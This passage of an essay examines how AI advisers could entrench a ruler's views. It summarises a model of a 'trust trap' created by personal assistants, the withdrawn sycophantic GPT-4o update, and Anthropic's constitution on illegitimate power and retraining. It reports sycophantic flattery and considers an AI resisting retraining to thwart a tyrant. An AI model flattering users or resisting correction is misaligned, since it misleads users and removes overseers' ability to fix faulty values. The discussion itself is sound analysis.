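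A ruler's subjects could also reinforce the ruler's opinions. If they all used an AI that had learned the ruler's values, they would gradually sound more like the ruler. A ruler who then listened to ordinary people would hear those same opinions repeated back, and might take this as proof that everyone had independently reached the same conclusion.

#### The trust trap

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model what happens to people with personal AI assistants when circumstances change and old values stop working well. Each assistant estimates its user's values from an average that gives more weight to recent ones. The assistant pulls the user towards this estimate, while experience pulls the user towards values that suit the new circumstances. People use the assistant as long as its estimate matches their values. They can therefore fall into a "trust trap", in which the estimate and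 the user's values match each other but neither suits the new circumstances.

In the simplest version, with one user and steady change, the distance between the user's values and the most suitable ones settles at

*v*(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

where *v* is the speed at which circumstances change, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user learns from experience. With the default settings that Tomašev and colleagues use in their simulations (*v* = 0.002, *α* = *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the user ends up 0.08 units behind. Without the assistant's pull, they would be 0.04 behind. If the pull is five times stronger, they are 0.24 behind.

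The distance between the user and the assistant is *v*/*λ*, or 0.02, in all three cases. The assistant therefore seems to understand the user equally well however far behind they fall, so the user gets no warning. In the model, sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even the mismatch that the user might otherwise notice.

A secure ruler could be especially vulnerable. Most people learn that their values are causing trouble when they suffer for it, but a ruler can make other people suffer instead. If that reduces *w* from 0.05 to 0.01, the default distance grows from 0.08 to 0.4. An adviser that updated its picture of the ruler faster would help, but even a perfectly up-to-date picture would leave the ruler a distance of *v*/*w* behind.

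All of this comes from equations and simulations, with no data on real users. The model also assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, and measures "best" by how well people get on in their society. Someone who opposed slavery in a slave-owning society would count as poorly adapted. The assistant in the model only slows changes in people's values and doesn't make those values more extreme, so the model is better at explaining how a ruler could get stuck than how they could become a fanatic.

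### Rules that developers build in

Developers can address several of these problems by training a model to raise the strongest considerations against what the user wants, and by not treating users' approval as proof that advice is good. OpenAI learned not to rely on approval after it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had gone with the users who tried the update beforehand and seemed to like it. It also said that letting the chatbot remember users made the flattery worse in some cases. A ruler's adviser would probably remember everything, and the ruler might be the only user whose approval counted.

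Developers can also limit what an AI will help a ruler do. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that forbids its AI model, Claude, to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. If Claude becomes convinced that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should treat this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated it. Yudkowsky recommends much the same self-distrust to people who feel sure they should take power.

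The rule would be most useful before a ruler was secure, when they still needed an AI's help to take control or build a loyal army. It would be less useful against a ruler who had come to power legally and asked only for help running the country. The constitution does tell Claude to consider whether power remains accountable to courts, elections and a free press, and a secure ruler's power would not be. None of these experiments tested whether an AI would advise such a ruler to give up power.

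A ruler who controlled the AI's training could remove the rule. Under the constitution, Claude should not resist retraining or shutdown, even if the people in charge of it are behaving terribly. It may then refuse to help them, but it shouldn't deceive them, sabotage their work or escape. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet reliably check whether an AI's values are good, so people need to be able to correct it. An AI that resisted retraining might protect people from a tyrant, but nobody could correct its values if they were bad.

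So the rule might stop a ruler from persuading Claude to help them, but not from replacing it with an AI that needed no persuading. Retraining would at least be a deliberate act, much harder to forget than a request for encouragement, which supports Herd's point about memory. But the ruler could tell themselves they were fixing a disloyal machine. A ruler who really wanted an adviser that could tell them they were wrong could give control of its training to people they could not dismiss, though that would already mean sharing some power.
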